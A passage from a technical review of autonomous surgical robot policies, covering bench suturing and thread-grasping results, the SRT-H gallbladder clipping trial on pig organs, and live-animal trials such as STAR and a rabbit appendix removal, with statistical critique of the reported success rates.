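- Needle throw (310 demonstrations). The right gripper drives the needle through both sides of the wound within 120 seconds, then pulls it free and returns to its starting position within another 60.
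- Knot tying (952 demonstrations). The right gripper wraps the thread around the left one, which takes the loose end and pulls it tight, within 120 seconds.

To measure accuracy, the researchers marked the target points in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The light was off during each attempt, so the ink was invisible to the policy. Afterwards, they switched the light on and measured how far the needle had missed the target points. The table gives the results for the throw, with ten attempts per row.

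| Policy | Target marked in the image | Needle through both sides | Needle pulled free | Average entry error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | No | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.2 mm |
| ACT | Yes | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.3 mm |
| π0 | No | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3.9 mm |
| π0 | Yes | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.0 mm |

Marking the target in the image reduced the average entry error by 59% for ACT and 74% for π0, compared with an unmarked image. The reduction was statistically significant for π0, but for ACT, Haworth and colleagues report a significant reduction only in the spread of the errors. The averages exclude attempts in which the needle never pierced the pad, so a policy that failed completely on the hardest attempts would look more accurate than it was.

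Driving the needle was easier than pulling it free, which requires the gripper to let go, find the emerging end and grasp it again. The π0 policy with a marked target aimed most accurately, with errors of about a millimetre, but it pulled the needle free in two of ten attempts.

None of these rows gives the success rate for a whole suture. When a task failed, someone reset the robot by hand before the next task. If success at driving the needle and success at pulling it free were independent, ACT with a marked target would do both in about 63% of attempts. A complete suture also requires picking up the needle and tying a knot, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that running the stages without resets would lower the rate further.

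### Holding the surgeon's thread

Wang and colleagues trained a cheap tabletop robot arm with two webcams to grasp a surgeon's trailing thread. One person steered it through all 160 demonstrations, which together last less than an hour. They then trained four policies, including SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model with about 450 million parameters, and gave each policy 20 attempts.

| Policy | Success | Wrong depth | Too far to one side | Success with the drape removed | Average time |
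| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 13.8 s |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 27.8 s |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 25% | 10% | 40% | 10.9 s |
| π0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 6.6 s |

With 20 attempts each, the order of the four is uncertain. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 53% to 89% for π0 and from 30% to 70% for ACT. The effect of the background is clearer. All the demonstrations took place over a blue surgical drape, which has far less visual variety than an operating room. When the researchers removed the drape and left the table and laboratory clutter in view, the diffusion policy fell from 13 successes to 2, and in the other 18 attempts it made no coherent effort to reach the thread. ACT mostly misjudged the depth, probably because it had learned to estimate distance from the background.

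Wrong depth was the most common failure for three of the policies and tied for most common for ACT. A single camera gives little information about how far away a thin thread is, because the thread looks almost the same when it is slightly nearer or further away. When Wang and colleagues removed the side camera, depth errors rose to between 40% and 65% of attempts. When they removed the camera on the arm instead, the robot more often missed to one side.

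More demonstrations did not fix this. π0 succeeded in 65% of attempts with 64 demonstrations and never did better than 75%. Even with all 160, every policy got the depth wrong at least a fifth of the time. A camera that measures depth, or a wider gripper that tolerates small misses, would probably help more than another hour of recordings.

π0 completed 23 of 25 stitches (92%) in the live trial, but this can't be compared with its 75% on the bench, because the surgeon in the live trial could nudge the thread into the gripper. The starting positions also differed: the pad and thread were in a new random position each time on the bench, while the surgeon sewed five stitches in a row on one wound. To find out how much the surgeon contributed, the researchers would have to score the live stitches by the stricter bench rule as well.

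Both failures came on the fifth and last stitch of a row. If failures were equally likely at every stitch, this would happen only one time in 25. Something about the end of the row, such as the position of the thread, may have caused them. In that case, the failure rate could be much higher on a longer wound.

### Whether more data helps

Demonstrations on a practice pad are easier to collect than recordings on real tissue. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether adding more practice-pad demonstrations helps. They trained three policies (ACT, π0 and Gr00t-H, a VLA pretrained on surgical robot data) to pick up a needle. The table shows the combined results for all three.

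| Training data | On the practice pad | On pig organs or bloodied chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 pad demonstrations | 48 of 60 | 17 of 120 |
| 1,000 pad demonstrations | 50 of 60 | 10 of 120 |
| 500 pad demonstrations and 500 surgical videos | 44 of 60 | 37 of 120 |

Doubling the number of pad demonstrations made little difference on the pad and, if anything, made the policies worse on tissue. Replacing the extra demonstrations with surgical videos more than doubled the successes on tissue. ACT's successes on pig liver and gallbladder rose from 1 in 20 to 10 in 20.

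Those videos have no kinematic data, so Chen and colleagues estimated the instrument's movement from the images. To test whether the estimates mattered, they retrained the policies on the same videos with every movement set to zero. Success on tissue then rose by only 2.5 percentage points over pad data alone, compared with 16.7 points with the estimated movements. This is strong evidence that the policies learned something about movement from the videos, and not just what tissue looks like. The estimated positions of the needle driver are off by about 6 mm on average, but the policies train on the change from one image to the next, so a constant error cancels out, as it does on the dVRK.

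Telling the policy where the needle lay in the first image also helped. With this information and the videos, Gr00t-H picked up the needle from pig tissue in 14 of 20 attempts.

The gain was larger for cutting the clipped tube in gallbladder surgery. Across the three policies, success on normal pig gallbladders rose from 7 of 60 to 32 of 60, and on abnormal ones from 10 of 60 to 24 of 60. Policies trained only on phantoms sometimes headed for the wrong tube, which in a patient could mean cutting a duct that should be left intact. They did this less often after the researchers added video.

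The cutting result doesn't show that any surgical video would work. The 700 cutting videos came from a research dataset that looks similar to the normal gallbladders in the test, with the duct on the same side of the image. The gain on abnormal anatomy, where the match was poorer, was a little over half as large. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a cutting policy on 1,400 phantom demonstrations, so they can't separate the effect of video from that of more data for this task. They did make that comparison for needle pickup, and the results favoured video.

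In *Surgical WAM*, published the same month, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used video without estimating any movements from it. Their world-action model predicts the robot's next movements and what the camera will show afterwards. It can learn to predict the camera view from ordinary surgical video, because later frames show what happened. The researchers then train the whole model on demonstrations with recorded movements. In use, the model predicts 16 movements, and the robot carries out four before the model predicts again from a new camera image.

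All the tests were in a simulator, on four tasks with 100 attempts each. Training on video first raised the average success rate from 63.5% to 77.8%. The largest gain, 22 percentage points, was on a two-armed task in which the robot passes a block between its grippers and puts it on a peg. The one-armed version improved by 20 points.

The 20-point gain depends on when training stops. After 80,000 training steps, the model with video training succeeded in 86% of attempts on the one-armed task and the model without it in about 66%. The model without video training kept improving and reached 79% after 160,000 steps. The model with it fell to 34% after 120,000 steps, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overfitting, or fitting the demonstrations too closely. If each model stops at its best point, the gain is 7 points, small enough to be chance. The model with video training still reached its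 best result in half as many steps. But finding that point on a real robot would require many test runs.

Bao and colleagues present the method as a way to manage with few labelled demonstrations, but they used 10,000, more than five times as many as SutureBot has, and didn't test smaller numbers. All 10,000 came from the simulator. Bao and colleagues say the benefit carries over to the real recordings in JIGSAWS, but they give no figures. Recordings can be used to test whether a model predicts the surgeon's next movement, but not whether a robot would have completed the stitch.

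General training on other robots has had mixed results. π0 was the best of Wang and colleagues' four policies, but it did worse than ACT on the needle throw in SutureBot and on nearly every test in Chen and colleagues' study. Hardware may be one reason, since Wang and colleagues used an ordinary tabletop arm, which is probably more like the robots in π0's earlier training data than a dVRK is. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large general model needs more surgical data before its earlier training helps.

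### Results by task

The success rates below can't be used to rank the policies, because the studies used different tasks, starting positions and rules for success. Where a study doesn't single out one kind of failure, the last column gives the stage or task where the policy did worst.

| Task and policy | Attempts | Success rate | Main failure or weakest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving a needle through a pad, ACT with marked target (Haworth and colleagues) | 10 | 90% | Pulling the needle free afterwards (70%) |
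| Grasping a thread alone, π0 (Wang and colleagues) | 20 | 75% | Wrong depth |
| Grasping a thread with a surgeon's help, π0 (Wang and colleagues) | 25 stitches | 92% | Large miss on the last stitch of a row |
| Picking up a needle and passing it across, π0.5 with early stop (Su and colleagues) | 20 | 60% | Passing it to the other gripper |
| Lifting and cutting off artificial tissue, π0.5 with early stop (Su and colleagues) | 20 | 80% | Cutting |
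| Cutting a clipped tube on a normal pig gallbladder, ACT trained on phantoms only (Chen and colleagues) | 20 | 15% | Wrong place, depth or tube |
| The same task, ACT trained on phantoms and video (Chen and colleagues) | 20 | 70% | The same errors, less often |
| Five stages of suturing in a simulator, separate policies (Wu and colleagues) | 100 | 52% | Errors carried over from earlier stages |
| Four tasks in a simulator, world-action model with video training (Bao and colleagues) | 400 | 78% | Passing a needle between grippers (62%) |

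## Trials on animal organs outside the body

Most of the bench policies attempted one task, or a few in a row, on pads and models that vary little. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that did seventeen tasks in a row on real tissue. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and succeeded on all eight without anyone steering it. The system, whose name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, builds on SRT, the 2024 project that got dVRK policies working with relative movements.

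### The seventeen tasks

SRT-H does the middle part of a gallbladder removal. Before it starts, a person has to free the duct and artery from the tissue around them until both are clearly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. Peeling the gallbladder off the liver comes afterwards and was not part of the trial. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, describe the training data and list the tasks in order:

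1. One arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls on it to spread the two tubes.
2. The other arm puts a clip at the bottom of the left tube, usually the duct, then returns to its starting position so that someone can load another clip.
3. It places a second clip close to the first and a third at the top of the tube, and returns after each.
4. With scissors in place of the clip applier, it cuts the tube and returns.
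5. It repeats the three clips, the cut and the returns on the right tube, usually the artery.

The sequence consists of one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns. The researchers fixed the order of these steps in advance, so the robot did not infer the steps from the recordings. It learned to recognise the next step from the images and to make the movements for that step.

The instructions also name the tubes by position ("left tube") rather than by anatomy. The robot clips and cuts both tubes, so if the duct and artery had swapped places, only the order would change. A third tube in view, such as a branch of the artery, would be a more serious problem.

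### Recording the demonstrations

Two research assistants, neither of them a clinician, recorded the demonstrations on a dVRK after a surgical resident experienced in gallbladder removal had trained them. One assistant recorded 31 of the 34 organs and 94% of the demonstrations, so SRT-H mostly copies one person's technique. This makes behaviour cloning easier, because the policy has fewer conflicting movements to average, but the data contain almost nothing about how surgeons differ. Lines and boxes in the operator's headset marked where the instruments should start, which made the recordings even more uniform.

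The set-up was also more controlled than an operation. A third robot arm held the organ almost upright, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp on the end of the duct kept bile from running out.

The assistants repeated each task an average of about 23 times per organ, which they could do only by leaving the tubes intact. They used clips with the latch disabled and closed the scissors partway. Only the last repetition used a working clip or a real cut. The researchers then edited the jaw angle in the cutting data so that the scissors appeared to close smoothly and completely. In most of the cuts SRT-H learned from, the scissors' approach was therefore recorded but the end of the closing motion was computed, so SRT-H could learn where to put the scissors from these examples but not how tissue behaves as the blades close.

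Sources differ on the size of the dataset. Hansen and colleagues list 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, a total of 18,343, and the durations they give add up to about 21 hours. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), also gives about 18,000. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* reports 16,506 demonstrations lasting about 18 hours, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, gives roughly 16,000 and 17 hours. The lower figures may come from an earlier or more heavily trimmed version of the dataset. The number of organs probably matters more than the number of demonstrations, because recordings on the same gallbladder all show the same anatomy.

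### One policy for instructions and one for movements

SRT-H divides the work between two neural networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a correction flag, which is either true or false;
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".

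The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and from a camera on each of the two instruments, and predicts about two seconds of movement. The robot carries out 30 time steps of that prediction when grasping and 20 when clipping or cutting, then the policy predicts again.

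One of the project's videos shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once. When this happens, the high-level policy should set the flag to true and replace "clip the left tube" with an instruction to move the arm. Once the applier is around only one tube again, the flag returns to false and clipping resumes.

The instruction also helps with conflicting demonstrations. An applier close to the duct moves forward and closes in a standard recording, but in a recovery recording it may first have to back away from nearly the same place. A policy trained on both sets using only the images might average the two movements, whereas the instruction indicates which one applies. In Hansen and colleagues' plots, the standard paths converge while the recovery paths spread out in many directions, which suggests that this distinction matters.

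A person can also supply the instructions, because they are in words. The team used people's instructions to improve the high-level policy with a version of DAgger, which trains a policy on corrections to its own attempts. People can name the right instruction much more easily than they can demonstrate the right movement at each moment. ZME Science, a news site, reports that people can override SRT-H by voice or touchscreen.

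### Recovery demonstrations

Like the SutureBot team, the data collectors staged mistakes and recorded the recoveries. They put an instrument in a bad position, such as beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, then corrected it and finished the task. These recordings make up 28% of the collection and cover grasping, clipping and cutting, but not the returns.

During training, the researchers set the correction flag to false for the standard recordings and true for the recoveries. The high-level policy could then learn which images require a correction, and the low-level policy could learn how to make one.

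Training on staged mistakes prepares the robot only for problems that people thought to stage. A policy may also fail in ways a person would not, such as pausing halfway to the duct. Feedback during the robot's own attempts can cover some of these cases.

### How often the high-level policy was right

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy was 97% accurate on the task instruction, 95% on the correction flag and 70% on the corrective instruction. The 70% is well above chance, because there were 18 corrective instructions to choose from and a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

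With a new choice every three seconds, a flag that is 95% accurate would still be wrong about once a minute, and a task instruction that is 97% accurate about once every 100 seconds. If these rates held during the trials, most of the wrong outputs did no lasting harm, probably partly because the next choice comes so soon. Suppose the robot needs a correction, and the flag is right 95% of the time and the instruction 70%. Both would be right 67% of the time, and if successive choices were independent, at least one of three would be fully right 96% of the time. But successive choices are not really independent, because if the instrument has barely moved, the next images look much the same and the policy may repeat its mistake.

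Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed corrections from false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 choices require a correction. A policy that misses five of the ten and raises no false alarms is 95% accurate, and so is one that catches all ten and raises five false alarms. The first policy leaves half of the robot's mistakes uncorrected, whereas the second wastes a little time.

### What the robot did and what people did

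In the main trial, SRT-H completed all seventeen tasks on all eight organs. ZME Science reports an average of about six self-corrections per operation. The project's videos show three of the mistakes: the applier reaching for both tubes, the applier overshooting its target, and the gripper missing the gallbladder.

People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments, which is normally a nurse's job, and the robot paused automatically while they did so. The sequence needs six clips and three changes between the clip applier and the scissors. The robot could not have finished without this help, but nobody had to guide its arms or choose its next step, so the help doesn't contradict the claim that the robot operated without human intervention.

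The team also tested SRT-H with red dye on the tissue to imitate blood. The training data did not include this, but SRT-H still performed well, according to the website. This is some evidence that the policy can cope with a change of colour, though the robot did not have to stop any bleeding.

### What eight successes establish

A robot that fails on a fraction p of organs has a (1 − p)⁸ chance of succeeding on eight in a row. If p is 10%, it has a 43% chance of finishing such a trial with a perfect record. If p is 20%, the chance is 17%.

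If the robot fails on each organ with probability p, it succeeds on all eight with probability (1 − p)⁸. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05 gives 31%. This one-sided limit is appropriate if we only want to know how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, and solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of 37%. By the one-sided limit, the eight successes are consistent with any failure rate from zero to almost a third.

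| Successes in a row, no failures | One-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Two-sided 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 12% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Counting tasks instead of organs adds no information about how often whole operations fail. Eight operations of seventeen tasks each make 136 successes, which puts the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate at 2.2% per task. A robot that failed 2.2% of tasks would fail at least once in 31% of seventeen-task operations, which is the same limit that counting organs gives. Counting tasks also treats tasks on the same organ as independent, although they share the same anatomy.

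The calculation for organs also assumes that each organ has the same chance of failure and that the result on one does not affect the result on another. The trials shared a type of robot, a laboratory and a general set-up, so an arrangement of lights or cameras that happened to suit the policy could have helped it every time.

The limit also applies only to organs like those in the trial. While collecting the training data, Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If they chose the eight test organs the same way, their result doesn't cover such cases. A robot that failed on every abnormal organ but no others would then have a perfect record in the trial, yet fail on about 10% of unselected organs.

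### Corrected errors and failed operations

The robot corrected itself six times per operation, or about 48 times over the whole trial, and none of the eight operations failed. Failed operations are what would harm a patient, but eight operations without a failure are too few to tell a very good robot from a moderately good one. Corrections are common enough to compare, and they show how much the robot depends on being able to recover.

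A robot that makes six mistakes per operation and recovers from 98% of them would complete 89% of operations. If harder anatomy doubled the number of mistakes, it would complete only 78%, even if it recovered just as reliably. The same doubling would have much less effect on a robot that made one mistake per operation, though both robots might succeed in eight operations out of eight before the change.

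Mistakes also differ in seriousness. A missed grasp delays the procedure by a few seconds, whereas an applier with its jaws around both tubes would clip them together if it closed. A useful record would list each mistake, how close it came to causing permanent damage, and whether the robot or a person corrected it. The number of self-corrections is only a rough substitute, because it may include false alarms and leaves out mistakes that the high-level policy fails to detect.

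The website argues that no learned robot is free of mistakes, and that it is important to build systems that recover from small, non-critical ones instead of trying to prevent every error. Recovery matters in long procedures because errors accumulate. If a robot has a 10% chance of a mistake in each of seventeen tasks and can't recover, it finishes the procedure 17% of the time. If it recovers from 95% of its mistakes, it finishes 92% of the time. To do as well without recovery, its chance of a mistake in each task would have to fall to 0.5%.

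The argument holds only for errors that are "small" and "non-critical". If the gripper misses the gallbladder, the robot can try again, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong tube, so it has to be right before it cuts. A sensible design would let the robot correct itself freely during the approach and require much stronger evidence before it closes the scissors.

### Testing SRT-H with parts removed

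To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team tested four reduced versions, which engineers call ablations:

- one with task instructions but no corrective instructions;
- one without the cameras on the instruments;
- one whose high-level policy had no extra training on people's corrections;
- one with a single network in place of the two policies.

They compared the versions on success, time and ability to recover from bad positions, and concluded that splitting the policy in two improves recovery.

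*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* reports that the version without instrument cameras placed the first clip in three of three trials, placed the third clip in two of three and cut the duct in two of three, or seven of nine overall. The full system completed all 64 clips and cuts in the main trial. If every task were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so the cameras probably help. The comparison is imperfect because the nine trials were separate tasks, while the 64 clips and cuts were parts of whole operations.

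If the reduced version succeeded at each clip and cut 78% of the time, it would complete all eight about 13% of the time. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only nine trials. The 95% interval for the success rate per task is 45% to 94%, so the chance of completing all eight could be anywhere from under 1% to 59%.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* also tests a cheaper way to run more trials. A model generates the video the camera would show after each movement, so a policy can operate inside the generated video. The version of SRT-H without instrument cameras succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine trials on real organs. But on practice-pad tasks, the simulated success rates exceeded the real ones by an average of 14 percentage points, and by 32.5 points when the researchers left failed attempts out of the model's training data. The gallbladder recordings contain recoveries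 but no failed attempts, so a model trained on them may also overestimate success.

### Speed and smoothness compared with a surgeon

In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but was nearly 41% slower, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. If that means 41% more time, a task that took the surgeon one minute would take the robot about 85 seconds.

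For this comparison, the researchers altered the instruments to make the movements of clipping and cutting without clipping or cutting anything. The surgeon and the robot could then work on the same organs, which removed differences in anatomy. The change also removed the part of the task where judgement about the tissue matters most. A surgeon may slow down or reposition the tube because a clip could slip, but neither the surgeon nor the robot faced that risk here.

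Shorter and smoother paths are not necessarily safer. In the arthroscopy study by Ovinnikov and colleagues, rewards that closely tracked the length of the camera's path correlated only weakly with a safety score. The robot's smoothness may also partly reflect its training data, in which instruments started from marked positions and researchers trimmed the uninformative parts of each recording. A comparison with several surgeons, using working clips and measuring tissue damage, would be more informative.

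### Cutting trials by the same laboratory in 2026

The policies that Chen and colleagues trained at the same laboratory in 2026 did much worse than SRT-H on pig gallbladders. Even with video, their ACT policy cut a clipped tube on normal organs in only 70% of its attempts, whereas SRT-H made all 16 of its cuts. The cutting videos came from Hansen and colleagues' collection, so the policies were trained partly on the same footage as SRT-H.

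Differences between the trials could explain the gap in results. Chen and colleagues had accurate movement data only from an artificial gallbladder, whereas SRT-H had thousands of recordings from real organs with accurate movement data. SRT-H also had a high-level policy that could make the scissors approach again. Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if it took more than 40 seconds or if a person had to stop it because it seemed likely to damage the tissue.

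Their results show how much success on a detached organ can depend on the data and the rules of the test, even with a similar robot in the same laboratory. They are not a failed repetition of the SRT-H trial. Chen and colleagues say that success on real tissue could still be much higher. Testing another eight organs at Johns Hopkins would narrow the interval for SRT-H a little, but a trial at a different laboratory on unscreened organs would test more of what could go wrong.

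### What would have to change for a living patient

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that moving from detached organs to living bodies poses several challenges and needs further study, according to ZME Science. Hansen and colleagues note that their data come from a single robot system and one phase of the operation, so it is uncertain how well the data would work for other robots.

The instrument cameras are a more immediate obstacle because, ZME Science reports, they are currently too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. With today's hardware, SRT-H would have to work inside a patient's abdomen without them, which makes it closer to the version that succeeded in seven of nine single tasks than to the one that succeeded in eight of eight operations. Smaller cameras or a policy that needs them less would solve this. Chen and colleagues tried to make their own policies less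 dependent on the instrument camera by hiding its image in a quarter of the phantom training examples, although their robot still had the camera during the tests.

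## Trials on live animals

The SRT-H trial used detached organs, but other robots have done parts of operations inside live pigs and rabbits. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), a robot sewed intestine using planning software that engineers had written for the task. Long and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), trained policies by trial and error in a simulator. Yee and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of surgery with hand-held instruments. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automated only the camera, partly using data on where surgeons look.

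| Trial | Live animals | What the robot did | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saeidi and colleagues | 4 pigs | Sewed two ends of intestine together | Approved the plan and the firing of the needle, corrected missed stitches | 57 of 86 stitches right first time |
| Long and colleagues | 1 pig | Held tissue back, picked up gauze, clipped a blood vessel | Supervised | All three tasks done, number of attempts not given in press accounts |
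| Yee and colleagues | 4 rabbits | Grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix | Placed the instruments, selected each phase | 3 of 4 operations completed |
| Gao and colleagues | 2 pigs | Moved the camera during kidney removal | Performed the surgery, took over the camera 4 times | Both operations completed |

### STAR: engineered planning and marked tissue

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joins two cut ends of intestine, an operation called anastomosis. A gap between stitches can let the contents leak into the abdomen. In each pig, a surgeon cut through a loop of small intestine, hung the open ends from the abdominal wall with threads and glued fluorescent markers to the corners of the tissue. One robot arm held a motorised suturing tool, and the other held a camera that detected the markers in near-infrared light and measured the shape of the tissue.

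1. A neural network detects the pause at the end of each breath from the motion of the markers.
2. The camera measures the tissue during the pause. Software plans stitches 3 mm apart and checks whether the tool would hit anything.
3. The operator approves the plan.
4. The robot moves to the next stitch in time with the breathing and, once the operator agrees, fires the needle. An assistant clears the loose thread and the robot pulls it tight.
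5. If a marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software suggests a new plan. Otherwise the robot continues with the old one.

Nobody demonstrated a stitch to STAR. Its neural network learned to recognise breathing, while engineers wrote the rules for suturing.

The robot placed 66% of the stitches correctly on the first attempt, compared with 83% on artificial intestine. For the other 29 stitches, the operator shifted the tool, by 3.9 mm on average, and the robot tried again. Corrections ranged from 4 of 24 stitches in one pig to 11 of 24 in another. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections in live animals to several causes absent from bench tests, such as swollen tissue that did not fit in the tool's jaws and pressure from the trocar that bent the tool.

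A surgeon sewed a fifth pig's intestine by hand and had to reposition the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, so STAR's correction rate looks no worse than a person's. But one control animal is too few to show that STAR did better. The surgeon finished in 26 minutes, while STAR took an average of 62.

All four pigs survived the planned week, and under the microscope their tissue had healed about as well as the control's. The researchers then inflated each join until it leaked or reached a limit of 1.2 psi. The surgeon's control join and two of STAR's reached the limit, while STAR's other two leaked at 0.12 and 0.23 psi. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks. That conclusion is generous, because half of the robot's joins leaked at less than a fifth of the pressure the control withstood.

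*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of surgical autonomy. It mentions the four pigs in the same sentence as its claim that STAR's stitches were more consistent than expert surgeons', but stitch spacing was compared in artificial intestine. There, STAR's spacing varied by 26% around its average, compared with 45% for surgeons using hand-held instruments and 41% for surgeons using a da Vinci. The researchers could not measure stitch spacing in the pigs after a week of healing.

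The markers are another obstacle to using STAR in patients, because regulators are unlikely to readily approve them for long-term implantation. The team trained a network to find the corners of the intestine without markers, but tested it on only 25 images of artificial tissue.

### Policies trained in a simulator

Long and colleagues trained their policies in SurRoL, a surgical simulator, so mistakes during training hurt no animals. The training rewarded the policies for doing the tasks. The team then ran them on Sentire, a surgical robot made by Cornerstone Robotics, without further training on the robot. The method used neither markers nor surgeons' recordings.

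Policies trained in simulation usually fail on live animals because real tissue doesn't look or move like simulated tissue. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes a system in which vision software identifies the objects in the endoscope image and estimates their distance. A second component converts this information into measurements the policy can use. The policy chooses the movement, and a conventional controller uses the live image to guide the instrument to its target. The policy therefore doesn't process raw images of tissue, which are the biggest difference between the simulator and a pig.

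CUHK reports that performance stayed stable when the lighting and the appearance of the tissue changed. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*, the team worked first on pig stomachs and then on one live pig of about 30 kg, under supervision. There was no human patient, although the headline calls the work a "clinical validation". Neither account gives the number of attempts or how often the supervisor intervened, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them.

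Clipping is the riskiest of the three tasks, since a clip on the wrong vessel may cut off an organ's blood supply. Electrosurgery cuts or seals tissue with heat from an electric current. Yee and colleagues used it in their own trial and note that none of the three tasks involved it.

### Recording a surgeon's own instruments

A rigid instrument in a trocar can move in only four ways. It can tilt up and down, swing sideways, rotate about its shaft, and slide in and out. Yee and colleagues could therefore record its position with a small unit on the part of the shaft that stays outside the body. A motion sensor in the unit measures the tilt and rotation. A second sensor shines light down the shaft and measures the distance r to the trocar. If the shaft is ℓ long from the unit to the tip, the instrument extends

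d = ℓ − r

beyond the trocar. A magnetic sensor on the handle measures the jaw opening, and another channel records when the surgeon presses the electrosurgery pedal.

These signals reach the computer late, each by a different amount. To measure the delays, the researchers had a robot arm move an instrument along known paths and compared the readings with the arm's position. In the first version of the unit, tilt and rotation arrived about 25 milliseconds late and depth 349 milliseconds late. If the instrument is advancing at 20 mm per second, a depth reading that old is wrong by about 7 mm. The policy would then learn to pair the current image with a position the instrument had already left.

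The researchers shifted each signal back by its own delay before matching it to the video. This could not fully correct the depth signal, because most of its delay came from software that smoothed the readings and so flattened fast movements. For the live operations, they built a wireless version with a faster distance sensor, which reduced the depth delay to about 60 milliseconds.

In the simulator, alignment produced a large gain for policies trained on cadaver recordings made with the older, slower unit. The newer unit had far less delay to correct, so alignment probably mattered less in the live rabbits.

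One operating session on four live rabbits produced 1,003 recordings. The researchers removed those that had missing data or contained no part of the procedure, which left 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes, an average of less than ten seconds each.

A rabbit has only one appendix, so in almost all the demonstrations the surgeon only rehearsed the cut, lifting the appendix with one instrument, closing the other on it and pressing the pedal with the current off. Only the last recording from each animal included a real cut. At most four of the 849 demonstrations show what happens when the current reaches tissue, and all 849 cover the anatomy of only four animals.

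The researchers trained a diffusion policy on these recordings. It receives the endoscope image and the positions of both instruments, and outputs their next movements, jaw openings and a signal to turn on the current. The surgeon's instruments had sometimes moved at 110 mm per second, more than twice the robot's speed limit, so the robot carried out the movements at half speed.

### Four rabbits in one day

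The team ran the policy once on each of four other rabbits, all on the same day. A surgeon placed the instruments, checked their positions and handed over control. In three rabbits, one arm grasped and lifted the appendix, and the other clamped it and cut it off with electric current. This took 34 seconds in the first, 17 in the second and 15 in the third, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In two of those three, some starting positions lay outside the range in the demonstrations, so the policy worked despite at least a modest distribution shift.

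These 15 to 34 seconds are a short but dangerous part of the operation. A person had already made the openings, and the policy's four phases (approach to grasp, lift, approach to cut, cut) do not include closing the stump.

In the fourth rabbit, the robot stopped at the handover. An arm with many joints can hold an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in different ways, and the left arm's joints were bent in a way that left it little room to move. A safety program that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand.

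A hospital would have to use the whole system, not just the policy, so the relevant result is three successes in four. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 19% to 99%, while an approximate formula gives a narrower interval of 30% to 95%. The policy alone succeeded three times out of three, but the exact interval for that result still starts at 29%.

The robot could switch on the current only under five conditions:

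- the policy's signal was above a threshold;
- the policy had requested current twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- someone had armed the system;
- the operator's safety switch allowed it.

Across the three operations, the current was on for 10.8 seconds, and the jaws were closed at every measurement during that time. This shows that the safety check worked, but not that the policy had learned to close the jaws first, because the check would have blocked the current if the jaws had been open.

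Yee and colleagues followed the rabbits for seven days, so the trial has no data on long-term outcomes. Scar tissue that blocks the bowel, for example, could take longer than a week to cause symptoms. The trial also had no comparison group of rabbits that a surgeon operated on entirely by hand.

Ten of the thirteen authors list an affiliation with Rosota Inc., a company in Seoul, and the paper was still awaiting acceptance at a 2027 robotics conference when they released it. For both reasons, an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the results. The authors have released their training recordings, so others can check the training, but not how the robot behaves in a live animal.

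### Why the surgeon selected the phase

The policy receives only the last 0.2 seconds of images and positions. That window is too short to show whether the robot is about to lift the appendix or has already lifted it, so the policy also needs a signal for the current phase. The researchers had trained a second network, the phase predictor, to supply this signal from the endoscope video.

In the live rabbits, the predictor agreed with the surgeon's choice of phase on 24.6% of the policy's steps, about the same as the 25% expected from picking one of the four phases at random. The images from the endoscope used with the robot differed from those in the training recordings, and the predictor did not generalize to them. Because the phases always come in the same order, the researchers had also allowed the predictor to move forwards but never back, so it could not recover from a premature jump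 to "cut".

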